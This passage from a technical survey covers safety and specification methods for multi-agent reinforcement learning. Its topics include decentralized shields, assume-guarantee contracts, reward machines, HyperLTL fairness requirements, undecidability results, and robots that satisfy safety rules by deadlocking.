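In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022) compute a central shield and then split it. For each state of the shield, their procedure starts from one joint action known to be safe and tries to add more actions to the agents' masks, keeping each one only if every resulting combination is safe. Because the agents do not communicate, each must also be able to work out the shield's next state from its own observations.

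In the example, the procedure could start from (0, 0). Trying action 1 for agent 1 first gives the masks {0, 1} and {0}, which allow the best joint action. Trying it for agent 2 first gives {0} and {0, 1}, which do not. Both results are equally safe, so a computation that considers only safety may return the worse one.

The loss may not matter much in practice. Melcer and colleagues found that agents with split shields performed about as well as agents with central ones in several tasks. In a poster on this work, Melcer (2024) reports no collisions during training or evaluation in grid worlds, including one where agents have momentum. Without a shield, agents collided thousands of times during training.

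The main drawback is having to compute the central shield first, which is practical only for very small teams. Earlier multi-agent shields also assumed that all agents observe the same information. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) set out to remove that restriction in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*.

### Relying on one another in a fixed order

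Engineers often verify large systems one part at a time. In assume-guarantee reasoning, they check each component separately, under stated assumptions about the others. The notation ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ means that component C guarantees G as long as A holds. If C₁ guarantees G₁ without any assumptions, and C₂ guarantees φ assuming G₁, then the two components together guarantee φ.

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) uses this reasoning to compute a separate shield for each agent, with no central shield. In one example, each car in a column brakes, coasts or accelerates once a second. It observes its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them, which must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. If two cars touch, both stop and can no longer be controlled.

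At first, the researchers required each car only to keep a safe gap to the car in front. Only the rear car can guarantee this, because any other car might be hit from behind and left unable to move. The researchers therefore let each car assume that the car behind will not hit it. The rear car needs no such assumption. Its shield guarantees that it will not hit the car ahead, so that car's assumption holds, and the same reasoning applies to each car up the column.

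This saves much computation. With two controlled cars and the maximum gap reduced to 50 metres, a central shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate shields took 3 seconds. With the full maximum gap of 200 metres, the researchers stopped the central computation after 12 hours, when it was less than 3 per cent complete. A single car's shield for that gap took 6.5 seconds, and they could reuse it for all nine controlled cars in a column of ten.

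Sometimes the agents must guarantee more than the team requirement includes. In a second example, ten chemical production units, each with a storage tank, supply one another and two consumers. No tank may overflow, and the tanks of the two units that supply the consumers must never run empty. One of these two units cannot guarantee this alone, because its outside supplier cannot meet the full demand. The researchers therefore required every tank to stay above empty, including the eight for which the team requirement set no minimum.

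A fixed order can also make learning easier. Once the shields prevent collisions from behind, each car is affected only by the cars ahead of it. The cars can then learn one at a time from front to back, which removes the moving-target problem because the policies of the cars ahead no longer change.

In the ten-car column, an episode's score was the sum of the gaps between cars over 100 seconds, and lower was better. Learning one car at a time brought the score down to 26,435. A single shielded policy that chose actions for all the cars did little better than random driving, which scored 71,871. MAPPO, trained without a shield but with a penalty for unsafe states, reached 16,854 in its best run, but its cars did this by driving very close together and risking a crash.

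The designer has to supply the guarantees and the order by hand. Brorholt and colleagues call finding suitable guarantees "an art" and leave automating it to future work.

### Obligations that depend on each other

Some sets of obligations can't be ordered so that each relies only on earlier ones. Suppose robots A and B carry a long beam, each is obliged to keep its own end up, and both ends fall if either robot lets go. Neither robot can guarantee that it will meet its obligation without relying on the other, so neither obligation can come first. One fix is for the designer to think of a replacement for A's obligation that A can meet alone, such as "A never lets go".

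Letting each agent assume that the other meets its obligation can be unsound. In the two-action example, suppose agent 1 must play 0 whenever agent 2 does, and agent 2 must play 0 whenever agent 1 does. These obligations do not guarantee that both play 0. If both play 1, neither condition applies, so both agents have met their obligations even though this is the only joint action the team requirement forbids.

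Adalat and colleagues avoid this mistake by checking all the obligations together. They call a set of obligations, one per agent, a contract. Each obligation is a safety formula that uses only the propositions assigned to that agent. A program checks a proposed contract as follows:

1. It translates each obligation into an automaton, as in the computation of an ordinary shield.
2. It combines the automata with a model of the environment. A combined state consists of the joint state and the current state of every automaton.
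3. It removes every combined state in which some obligation has already been violated.
4. It keeps a remaining state only if every agent can have a non-empty mask there such that all combinations of allowed actions lead to states that are still in the set. It repeats this step until nothing changes.

The contract passes if the obligations together imply the team's formula and the starting state is still in the set. The masks found in step 4 then become the agents' shields. This is the safety game used for a central shield, except that one safe joint action is no longer enough to keep a state in the set.

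The beam contract passes because, when both ends are up, the masks {hold} and {hold} allow only one joint action, which keeps both ends up. The two conditional obligations fail because they permit (1, 1) and so do not imply the team's formula.

A passing contract is safe because the team never leaves the set of states that the program kept. The team starts in this set, and every combination of allowed actions from a state in the set leads to another state in it. No state in the set violates an obligation, so all the obligations hold throughout the run, and together they imply the team's formula. Each agent can rely on the others because the program has checked every combination of actions that their masks allow, so the proof never has to assume an obligation holds in order to prove it.

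Each agent must be able to work out its own mask from its observations and the name of the contract in use. Sharing a contract also stops the agents from following parts of different safe plans.

### The Pressure Plate task

One of the test tasks has two doors, two "holders" and a runner. Door k, where k is 0 or 1, is open only while holder k stands on its pressure plate. The runner must pass through the doors to reach a goal, and until it gets there it must always have a way back. The propositions are:

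- Z: the goal has been reached
- I_k: the runner is in doorway k
- A_k: the runner is past door k
- B_k: the runner can get back to the near side of door k
- H_k: holder k has not abandoned its plate before the goal is reached

The team's formula covers both doors:

G[((¬Z ∧ (I₀ ∨ A₀)) → B₀) ∧ ((¬Z ∧ (I₁ ∨ A₁)) → B₁)].

Suppose the runner has passed door 0 and holder 0 steps off its plate. The door closes, so A₀ is true while B₀ and Z are false, which violates the formula. The runner cannot prevent this. A mask that is safe whatever the holders do must therefore keep the runner away from both doors, so the runner can never reach the goal.

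The contract that passed the check is

⟨G H₀, G H₁, team formula⟩.

The first two obligations belong to the holders and the third to the runner. The contract implies the team's formula because the runner's obligation is that formula. The holders' obligations make the formula possible to satisfy. Once a holder is in position, its mask excludes every move off the plate until the goal is reached, so the runner's mask can allow the move through the open door. How the labelling function computes B_k also matters, as a later section explains.

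The search covered only two candidate contracts for this task, and one passed. The researchers had already supplied the idea of holding the doors by including H_k among the propositions available to the holders, so the program only confirmed that holding them would work.

### Choosing among contracts

Often several contracts pass the check. In the corridor, one might let A go first and another B. Both are safe, but one may earn more. Adalat and colleagues build a library of passing contracts before training starts. During training, a bandit algorithm, which chooses among options with unknown payoffs, selects a contract for the next five or ten episodes. After trying each contract once, it selects the one with the highest value of

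μ_C + β √(log(1 + N) / N_C).

Here μ_C is the average team reward under contract C, N_C is the number of times the algorithm has selected C, and N is the total for all contracts. All three give recent results more weight, because the agents are still learning. The second term favours contracts that the algorithm has rarely tried, and β sets how strongly. The team changes contracts only between episodes, so every episode runs under a single contract that has passed the check. The agents have to agree on the contract then, but they don't need to communicate during an episode.

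The evaluation compared 15 algorithm variants on six tasks. In the table, a "factorised shield" is a set of masks, each of which is safe whatever the other agents do.

| Task | Team requirement | Contracts considered | Contracts passed | Factorised shield exists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | Gaps between cars stay safe. | 12,001 | 22 | yes |
| Connector | Reserved routes stay clear. | 4,097 | 81 | no |
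| Flatland | No train is deadlocked. | 4,097 | 337 | yes |
| Level-Based Foraging | No attempt to load food fails. | 4,097 | 390 | yes |
| Pressure Plate | The runner can always get back. | 2 | 1 | no |
| RWARE (a warehouse) | Empty robots make way for robots with requested shelves. | 1,369 | 16 | no |

In Connector, an agent cannot stop a teammate from entering its reserved route. In RWARE, an empty robot and the loaded robot behind it may have to coordinate their moves in the same step, and the empty robot may have no action that is safe regardless of what the loaded one does. Contracts made decentralised shields possible in both tasks. Where factorised shields exist, teams with contracts earned more reward than teams with those shields, and came closer to the reward of a shielded team under central control.

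The 15 variants did not include masks grown from a central shield, so these comparisons do not show how contracts would perform against such masks. Few of the passing contracts included obligations stricter than the team's formula, with one or two such contracts in each of five tasks and none in RWARE. In RWARE, checking the masks together was therefore enough to produce a shield without extra obligations. The teams were also small, with three learning agents in Pressure Plate and two in every other task.

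Unlike an ordinary shield, the method needs a finite model of the environment that is exact in every respect relevant to safety. The search limited formulas to depth 2, where a single proposition has depth 1. This allowed G p but not more deeply nested obligations. The settings for all six tasks also excluded "weak until". The search therefore could not have produced a turn-taking rule such as (¬atB) W doneA, which keeps B off the chute until A has delivered.

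If the library contains a contract that allows the best safe policy, the team can achieve the best safe reward. Nothing guarantees that the library contains such a contract, or that the bandit algorithm will settle on it. The search becomes much harder as the team grows, because with 64 possible obligations per agent, two agents have 4,096 contracts and ten agents have about 10¹⁸. The safety proof requires every agent to obey its mask. A later section considers agents that break the assumptions others rely on.

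### Dividing a task

The contracts so far contain only safety formulas, so they cannot require agents to finish anything. Researchers often divide a task using a reward machine, an automaton that reads events and gives rewards, much like the automaton for making shears in the previous section.

*Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Neary, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three agents. Agent 1 must reach a goal, but coloured regions block the agents' paths until an agent presses the matching buttons. Agent 1 presses the yellow button, which lets agent 2 reach the green one. Agent 2 presses the green button, which lets agent 3 join agent 2 at the red button. The red button works only if two agents stand on it together. Once they do, agent 1 can cross the red region to the goal.

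A reward machine for the team tracks this whole sequence. To obtain a machine for one agent, the method keeps only the events that this agent can observe:

| Agent | Button and goal events it observes | Its part of the task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yellow, red, goal | Press yellow, wait for red, go to the goal. |
| 2 | yellow, green, red | Wait for yellow, press green, hold red with agent 3. |
| 3 | green, red | Wait for green, hold red with agent 2. |

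The division is valid if the individual machines, running together, behave the same way as the team's machine. Each agent can then learn its part separately. In tests, agents trained this way needed less experience than agents that learned independently without such machines. The designer still had to write the team's machine by hand.

Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesising Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, generate the machines from an ATL formula. For the button task, the formula is

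⟨⟨1, 2, 3⟩⟩(true U goal),

which means that the three agents together can eventually reach the goal. A model checker looks for a plan in a simplified model of the environment. In this plan, each agent's choices may depend only on what that agent can observe. The method turns the plan into a reward machine for the team and one for each agent, so nobody has to check separately that the division is valid.

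The formula can include a safety condition φ, as in φ U goal. If φ fails before the team reaches the goal, every agent's machine moves to an error state from which the agent can no longer earn a reward. This assumes that every agent can observe the failure, but a robot with only local sensors may not be able to.

The method also gives limits on the team's chance of success. If agent i completes its part with probability V_i when the whole team acts together, the probability V that a team of n agents succeeds satisfies

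max(0, V₁ + … + V_n − (n − 1)) ≤ V ≤ min(V₁, …, V_n).

If three agents each succeed with probability 0.95, the team succeeds with probability between 0.85 and 0.95. With 25 such agents, the lower limit is 0, so the team has no guaranteed chance of success.

In the button task and a meeting task with ten agents, the generated machines worked about as well as handwritten ones. With 25 agents, learning took a similar number of steps, but finding the plan took 23 hours. Each generated machine also follows a single plan. In a task where an agent must deliver coffee and mail, the generated machine required the agent to fetch the mail first, while a handwritten machine allowed either order. The agent learned faster with the generated machine under one learning algorithm, but slower under another that could use the handwritten machine's extra freedom.

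### Contracts with deadlines and success rates

In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, Klukas and Neary (2026) divide tasks among agents with different abilities, using contracts that do not name the agents that will carry them out. Each contract covers one or more events, such as pressing a particular plate. It gives every event a time limit and a minimum probability of success, and includes an automaton for tracking progress and a rule for choosing the next event.

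In Klukas and Neary's example, a king, a knight and a rook move through a maze roughly as they do in chess. They must hold down pressure plates to open gates so that the king can reach a throne. In one plan, the team must press the yellow plate twice. The first time, only the knight can reach it, by jumping over walls. The second time, the knight is needed on the blue plate, so the rook must press the yellow one. A method that assigns all yellow-plate events to the same agent cannot represent this plan, so Klukas and Neary treat the two presses as separate events.

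They prove that the team's automaton can then be divided without searching for a suitable division. Each event gets a small automaton with three states: the event may be needed later, is available now, or can no longer be needed. Together, these automata reproduce the original exactly under certain conditions, including that the original has a single final state the team can always reach.

The team's chance of success depends on the chance of success for each event. If a plan needs seven events in a row and each succeeds with probability 0.99, the plan succeeds with probability 0.99⁷ ≈ 0.93. An optimiser assigns agents to events and sets the probability required for each event so that the team meets its target with as little further training as possible. The agents train, the program measures their success rates, and the optimiser revises the plan.

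In the maze, the king was supposed to press the yellow plate first but succeeded in only 1 per cent of attempts after about 940,000 training steps. The optimiser switched to another route and later gave some of the king's and rook's jobs to the knight. The six success rates reported for the final plan multiply to about 0.96, and the team completed the maze in the one demonstration run.

The guarantee for the team depends on a strong assumption about agents that are not working on the current event. Each must have an idle policy that leaves the environment unchanged and does not interfere with the agents at work. If D is the group at work, −D the other agents and e the environment, the transition probabilities must split into two factors:

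P(s′_D, s′_−D, s′_e | s, a) = P_D(s′_D, s′_e | s_D, s_e, a_D) · P_−D(s′_−D | s_−D, a_−D).

The maze satisfies this assumption because pieces can share a cell, so an idle piece never blocks another. The warehouse corridor violates it, because if A delivers its parcel and then stands idle at the chute, B can never deliver. The assumption therefore rules out the kind of conflict that makes a rule against collisions necessary. The method also works on only one event at a time, so agents cannot do independent jobs in parallel.

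Klukas and Neary tested the method on three other tasks, including the button task, with five training runs each. It succeeded in every final test, while the comparison methods' success varied by task. In short timing tests, the comparison methods took about 7 to 11 times as long to train. However, they used neural networks while the new method used simple tables, so the contracts may not explain the difference in training time.

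The success rates are also only estimates. A contract requires an agent to reach the minimum probability from every starting point, but the program estimates the average success rate from 128 test episodes with sampled starting points. Even if all 128 succeed, an engineer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the average is above 97.7 per cent. The maze contracts required rates between 97 and 100 per cent, so 128 episodes were too few to confirm the stricter ones. An agent can also have a high average success rate and still usually fail from a particular starting point.

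## Which collective requirements are out of reach of these logics?

Most of the formulas so far describe a single run of the team. For requirements that go beyond a single run, the chosen logic may have no formula, or the formula may exist but no algorithm can decide for every team whether the agents can satisfy it. A richer logic can supply a missing formula, but it usually makes the computation harder.

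### Requirements that compare runs

Suppose robots A and B share a charger that takes one robot at a time. The designer wants equal treatment, meaning that neither robot should systematically get the charger later than the other in the same situation. In one run, both robots ask at step 0, and A charges before B. This run does not violate the rule, because one robot had to go first. Whether the team follows the rule depends on whether it could also produce the mirror run, in which both ask at step 0 and B goes first.

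LTL cannot express this rule. A team that can produce both runs is fair, and a team that can produce only the run with A first is not. A team satisfies an LTL formula if all its runs do. The unfair team's only run is also one of the fair team's two, so the unfair team satisfies every formula that the fair team does.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call such a requirement a hyperproperty. A trace property is a set of allowed traces, and a system satisfies it if all its traces are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of allowed systems, each represented as a set of traces.

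A small change of wording can turn a trace property into a hyperproperty, or the reverse. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a limit of one second on a computer system's mean response time. If the limit applies to each run, it is a trace property. If it applies to the mean over all runs, it is a hyperproperty, because a slow run is acceptable as long as enough other runs are fast. Designers can often use a stricter rule about single runs instead. For the charger, they could require the robots to take turns whenever both ask at once, which LTL can express.

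To write the original rule, the designer can use HyperLTL, which Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*. It adds "for every run" (∀) and "there is a run" (∃) to LTL, and marks each proposition with the run it refers to:

∀π ∃π′. G[(askA_π ↔ askB_π′) ∧ (askB_π ↔ askA_π′) ∧ (getA_π ↔ getB_π′) ∧ (getB_π ↔ getA_π′)],

where ↔ means "exactly when". Read aloud: "For every run π there is a run π′ such that, at every step, B asks in π′ exactly when A asks in π, A asks in π′ exactly when B asks in π, and the same holds for getting the charger."

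A team that lets A go first 99 times out of 100 satisfies the formula, because the formula only constrains what can happen, not how often. Requiring the same treatment in every mirrored pair of runs would be too strict. If both robots request the charger at the same time throughout a run, that run is its own mirror image, so both would have to get the charger at the same step.

Training can also destroy this kind of fairness. Robots that choose at random can produce both orders, but after training they may always let A go first. Removing runs from a system never violates a trace property, so a shield's guarantee holds whatever policy the agents learn. But because a shield works by removing runs, it cannot supply a missing mirror run. Clarkson and Schneider prove that removing runs also preserves safety hyperproperties, whose violations show up in finitely many finite runs, but their result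 does not cover the charger rule, which is not a safety hyperproperty.

In the survey *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner (2025) explains how much computation checking requires. If a formula has only ∀ quantifiers, a program can run copies of the system side by side and check an ordinary LTL formula on the combination. For two copies of the corridor, this means 144² = 20,736 pairs of joint states. Each switch between ∀ and ∃ can add another exponential to the complexity. Monitoring is harder still, because no number of observed runs can show that the charger rule fails when the missing mirror run might come next.

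Finkbeiner notes that HyperLTL cannot express that all runs meet a common deadline unless the designer names the deadline. For example, it cannot express "there is some step by which every run has delivered both parcels", although even LTL can express "every run delivers both parcels by step 20".

### Training with HyperLTL formulas

*HYPRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) presents a method for training agents on HyperLTL formulas. In its main example, a firefighter and a medic move on a grid of nine cells. The firefighter must put out three fires, and the medic must reach two victims, one of them in a burning cell. They must stay within two cells of each other, and the medic may not enter a burning cell until the firefighter has been there. The formula begins ∀τ₁ ∃τ₂, which means that for every path τ₁ of the firefighter, there is a path τ₂ of the medic that meets all the conditions.

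The method, HypRL, first replaces "there is a path" with a function that computes the medic's path from the firefighter's, a standard step in logic called Skolemization. It then scores the rest of the formula with a robustness value, much as in STL, and uses that score as the reward for an ordinary learning algorithm.

Hsu and colleagues compared HypRL with a shield on the four grid maps that ElSayed-Aly and colleagues used. The figures are averages after 1,000 training episodes.

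| Map | Steps, CQ-learning alone | Steps, with shield | Steps, with HypRL | Collisions, CQ-learning alone | Collisions, with shield | Collisions, with HypRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 28.0 | 17.4 | 7.6 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Pentagon | 36.5 | 75.2 | 11.9 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.53 |
| SUNY | 12.0 | 11.5 | 12.5 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| MIT | 41.3 | 33.5 | 23.2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

HypRL's agents reached their goals fastest on three maps, but only the shield prevented every collision. On ISR and Pentagon, HypRL's agents collided more often on average than agents with no safety method, although the results vary so much that this may be due to chance.

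In the fire example, the medic trained with HypRL reached the victims after 144 steps on average, compared with 787 for agents trained on a hand-designed reward. On a grid of 25 cells, agents trained on the hand-designed reward did not succeed within 10,000 steps, while those trained with HypRL needed about 8,000, which is still a lot for such a small grid. HypRL also did better than hand-designed rewards in a treasure-collecting game and in a domino-matching puzzle.

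The method assumes that the agents can observe the whole state and does not yet support agents that act on local information alone. Its robustness functions were also written by hand.

In these tests, each "trace" is the path of one agent, so the formulas compare agents within one run of the team. If a trace records the joint state, LTL can already express "stay within two cells" and "the medic waits for the firefighter". The charger rule compares separate runs of the whole team, but none of these tests does, so they don't show whether HypRL could teach a team that kind of fairness.

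### What rewards can and cannot express

If a formula is hard to write, a designer may hope to express the requirement as a reward instead. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) show that this sometimes fails. They study Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step and not on the history. One task that no such reward captures is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions will do. In LTL, this is simply

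G left ∨ G right ∨ G up ∨ G down.

In another of their examples, an agent has two actions and must choose a different one in each of two states. A reward that makes both ways of doing this optimal makes both actions optimal in each state, so choosing the same action in both states is also optimal.

Something similar happens when two robots receive separate rewards, each for its own move. Suppose exactly one of them should enter the chute, and the total reward is at its maximum, M, whichever one enters. The totals for "both enter" and "both wait" then add up to 2M, because they contain the same four individual rewards. Neither total can exceed M, so both equal M, and the robots earn as much when both enter and crash as when only one enters. A reward for the joint action avoids this problem.

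Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a known, finite environment or reports that none exists.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a single reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. Suppose one policy has robots A and B deliver 5 parcels each, a second has A deliver 12 and B none, and a third does the reverse. A designer who cares most about the worst-off robot prefers the equal split. But with any positive weights, the better of the two lopsided policies scores higher than the equal split, because the lopsided policies' scores average 6 times the total weight and the equal split scores only 5 times. The theorem applies when the reward must rank all policies as the designer does. If the designer only needs one particular deterministic policy to come out best, some reward can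 always achieve that.

Skalse and Abate also consider requirements about what an agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". For one known environment, a designer can list the states with no way back and penalise them, but no single reward works in every environment. LTL cannot express the requirement directly either, because it describes only what does happen. ATL can:

⟨⟨ ⟩⟩ G ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F start.

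In the Pressure Plate task, the runner must always have a way back. Adalat and colleagues could use an LTL formula for this requirement because the labelling function had already computed whether a way back existed.

Rewards and LTL can each express objectives that the other cannot. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective by the policy rankings each can produce. A tiny change to a policy can change its expected discounted reward only slightly, but it can sharply change the probability of satisfying an LTL formula. Suppose robots collide with a probability of one in a million at each step of an endless run. With a penalty of 1 per collision and a discount factor of 0.99, the expected penalty is only 0.0001, but the probability of satisfying G ¬collide is 0, compared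 with 1 for robots that never collide. Reward machines have the same limitation as ordinary rewards.

Conversely, LTL cannot strictly rank three policies that each produce a single run, because a formula is either true or false of each run. If the robots deliver in 3 steps, in 30 steps or never, any formula gives at least two of these runs the same value. A reward for early delivery ranks all three. Subramani and colleagues also show that averaging a score over runs cannot express the requirement "succeed with probability at least 0.5, and more makes no difference". The designer has to apply the threshold after averaging.

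A comparison of ways to state objectives found none that is both among the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. The comparison covers only policies that ignore history, so it does not apply to a robot that remembers who went last.

### Questions that no algorithm can settle

Agents that act separately usually observe different things. In 1990, Pnueli and Rosner proved that no algorithm can decide, for every LTL formula, whether such agents can satisfy it. *Distributed Synthesis for Parameterized Temporal Logics* (2017) recounts that two processes with different inputs are enough to make this undecidable.

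Whether agents can satisfy a given HyperLTL formula is also undecidable. HyperLTL can express the condition that A acts only on what it has observed, by requiring A to act the same in any two runs that have looked the same to it so far. A program that could decide the question for every HyperLTL formula would therefore also solve Pnueli and Rosner's problem.

ATL meets the same obstacle when agents have partial information and remember everything they have observed. For years, researchers cited this result without a published proof, until Dima and Ţiplea (2011) gave one in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. The formula in their proof is as simple as a ban on collisions:

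⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ G ok.

The proof relies on the fact that no algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it ever halts. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. Dima and Ţiplea turn any such machine into a game with finitely many states, in which a third agent's choices determine which cell of the tape a run represents. Some runs represent the border between two cells. Agent 1 cannot distinguish the run for a cell from the run for the border on that cell's right, and agent 2 cannot distinguish the run for that border from the run for the next cell.

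Suppose the machine is reading cell 2 and must move right to cell 3.

1. In the run for cell 2, agent 1 can keep "ok" true only by announcing the move.
2. The run for the border looks the same to agent 1, so it makes the same announcement there.
3. In the border's run, agent 2 can now keep "ok" true only by repeating the announcement.
4. The run for cell 3 looks the same to agent 2, so it repeats the announcement there too, which marks cell 3 as the one the machine now reads.

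The agents thus have to simulate the machine's whole computation, spread over many runs. If the machine halts, they have no move that keeps "ok" true, so they can keep it true forever exactly when the machine never halts. A program that could check every such formula could therefore also decide whether any Turing machine halts.

This rules out a method that works for all teams, but a program may still find the answer for a particular one. Several restrictions also make the question decidable again:

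- **Ranked knowledge.** An algorithm exists if the agents can be put in order so that each knows at least as much as the next. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, extend this to ATL*. It excludes two robots whose cameras each show something the other's does not. *Hierarchical Information and the Synthesis of Distributed Strategies* (2015) allows the order to change during a run.
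- **Sharing on contact.** In *Asynchronous Games over Tree Architectures* (2012), processes exchange what they know whenever they synchronise. The result excludes networks whose links form a loop.
- **Simpler formulas.** *Synthesis in Presence of Dynamic Links* (2020) covers two processes whose communication link changes over time. The formulas may describe the link but not the content of messages, and the algorithm's running time is a fourfold exponential.
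- **Limited memory.** If agents have no memory, a program can try all their strategies, but they can no longer take turns based on who went last. Bounded synthesis instead tries controllers up to a fixed size and then raises the limit. It may search forever if no controller exists.

Engineers often give every robot in a team the same program. *Symmetric Synthesis* (2017) proves that requiring identical processes can make the synthesis problem undecidable, even when the processes can be ranked by how much they know.

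The contract and split-shield methods in the previous section avoid these results by searching only for solutions of a fixed form. If the search fails, a solution of another form may still exist.

### The size of the joint state space

A decidable problem can still be far too large to solve in practice. On a warehouse floor with 1,000 cells, ten robots have 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ combinations of positions. A computer examining a billion combinations per second would need about 32 trillion years to check them all. Checking a formula that compares two runs squares the number of combinations to 10⁶⁰.

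Treating the robots as interchangeable reduces the 10³⁰ combinations only to about 3 × 10²³. Sahin and colleagues' counting method avoids listing them, but only if all the robots have the same dynamics and the formula does not track any individual robot over time.

### Teams of unknown or changing size

A formula that names robots A and B does not cover robot C, but a warehouse designer may want a guarantee for every team size, or for a team that robots join and leave during a run.

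No algorithm can decide, for every rule, whether it is safe for any number of robots. A row of robots can simulate a Turing machine if each robot stores one symbol of the tape and the robots pass a token to mark the cell the machine is reading. If the machine halts, it has used only finitely many cells, so a long enough row reaches the halting state. Deciding whether every row avoids that state therefore means deciding whether the machine runs forever, which no algorithm can do for all machines. A program can check each length separately, but a rule that is safe at every length up to 100 may still be unsafe at 101.

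Some systems have a structure that allows a proof for any number of agents. In the column of identical cars studied by Brorholt and colleagues, each car's shield relies on a guarantee from at most one neighbour, so the same argument can be repeated along a column of any length. Zhang and colleagues' theorem about learned barrier functions also covers any team size, provided the function meets its condition everywhere.

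If a team's membership changes during a run, the designer can set a maximum size and give each possible robot a proposition "active". This keeps the formula in ordinary LTL, but the computation must allow for the largest team from the start.

Counting propositions are more flexible because they need no list of names and keep their meaning as robots come and go. But counts don't identify individual robots. If the label at every step shows only that one robot is waiting for the charger, it could be a different robot each time, or the same one while newcomers keep going ahead of it. Specifying that every robot must eventually charge therefore requires tracking each robot separately.

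### Harms that build up from harmless actions

Suppose each robot in a warehouse aisle delays every other robot there by two seconds. The total delay for n robots is then 2n(n − 1) seconds, which is 180 seconds for ten robots and 1,740 for thirty. A rule about pairs of robots would not detect this problem, because the delay within each pair is harmless.

A counting formula can cap the number of robots in a region. The formula

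G ¬[inAisle, 21]

allows at most 20 robots in the aisle at once. The cap prevents the worst congestion but does not determine which robot must stay out. When the aisle holds 20 robots and two more arrive, they need a further rule, such as a fixed order of priority.

Other harms accumulate over time. Suppose a floor cracks if it is crossed more than 1,000 times in a day. The usual robustness value of an STL formula does not help, because it takes the smallest or largest value over an interval, not the sum. The designer can instead store the day's crossing count in the joint state and have the labelling function label a state "overload" when the count exceeds 1,000. The requirement is then an ordinary safety property, G ¬overload, but the count multiplies the number of joint states by about a thousand.

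A contract can divide the limit among the robots. If each of 50 robots may cross at most 20 times a day, the total never exceeds 1,000, and each robot needs to count only its own crossings. But some capacity may go unused, because if half the robots stand idle, the rest can make only 500 crossings a day.

Some harms, such as delay, have no natural threshold. Each extra second is slightly worse than the last, and the designer wants less delay overall. A cost summed over the episode suits such harms better than a formula, although a limit on expected cost allows some very bad episodes if enough others are good. All these methods also require the designer to know which quantity to count. If the joint state contains no record of crossings, no formula over its labels can limit them.

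## How can a team satisfy the specification and defeat its purpose?

Even when a logic can express a requirement, the designer's formula may allow behaviour it was meant to forbid. Training favours whichever behaviour that satisfies the formula earns the most reward, so agents tend to learn to exploit a loophole if doing so earns more reward.

### Robots that never move

Robots that wait forever satisfy G ¬collide, and even a reward for deliveries does not always keep them moving. Suppose robots A and B drive straight at each other in open space and must stay at least 0.5 m apart. Under the barrier condition, each controller picks the permitted velocity nearest to the planned one. For A this gives

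v_A = v̂_A + μ(p_A − p_B),

where v̂_A is the planned velocity and μ ≥ 0 measures how hard the constraint pushes back. The push acts along the line between the robots, so it slows them but does not turn them aside. As the distance approaches 0.5 m their permitted speeds shrink to zero, and they end up facing each other, still trying to drive on. They never violate the distance requirement and never reach their goals.

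In *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*, Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019) describe this kind of deadlock as a force equilibrium, in which the pull towards the goal and the push from the constraint cancel out. They prove that deadlocks form a bounded set on the boundary of the safe region. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) finds that deadlock occurs when the robots are on the brink of violating the safety rule, and that the standstill keeps them safe. Both papers give a decentralized algorithm that provably resolves deadlocks and brings the robots to their goals. The researchers tested it in simulation and on small wheeled robots.

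Other methods try to prevent deadlock by treating the robots differently. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) makes one robot speed up and the other slow down, changing both speeds as little as possible. If the first must go at least twice as fast as the second and both plan to drive at 0.5 m/s, the nearest permitted speeds are 0.6 and 0.3 m/s. This helps at a doorway, where one robot can pass first, but not in a one-lane corridor, where one robot has to reverse. In *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026), Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou use a "yielding matrix", a table of numbers that sets how strongly each robot gives way to each of the others. They prove that deadlock cannot occur if the matrix and the robots' planned controls meet certain conditions. They widen the safety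 margin to allow for limited braking power, and they tested the method in simulation.

Shields can cause the same standstill, as with the two robots beside the chute whose masks allow them only to wait. Papers on shields often call a system "deadlock-free" if every agent always has at least one permitted action. By that definition these two robots are deadlock-free, although a roboticist would call them deadlocked.

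### Keeping progress possible

The obvious reply is to add a liveness requirement:

G ¬collide ∧ F doneA ∧ F doneB.

Robots that wait forever now violate the specification. However, a shield blocks actions that could make a violation unavoidable, and waiting one more step never makes a violation unavoidable.

A deadline lets the shield force progress. In the corridor, the quickest safe way to deliver both parcels takes three steps. If both must be down the chute by step 20, the shield can let the robots wait for 17 steps and must then make them drive. This works only if the robots move reliably, because no strategy can guarantee the deadline if a wheel can slip any number of times.

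Even without a deadline, a shield can still keep the goal reachable. Suppose a one-way ramp leads out of cell 6. A robot that rolls down it can no longer crash, so an ordinary safety shield allows the move, but the robot can no longer deliver either. A shield that preserves liveness blocks the ramp until the robot has delivered.

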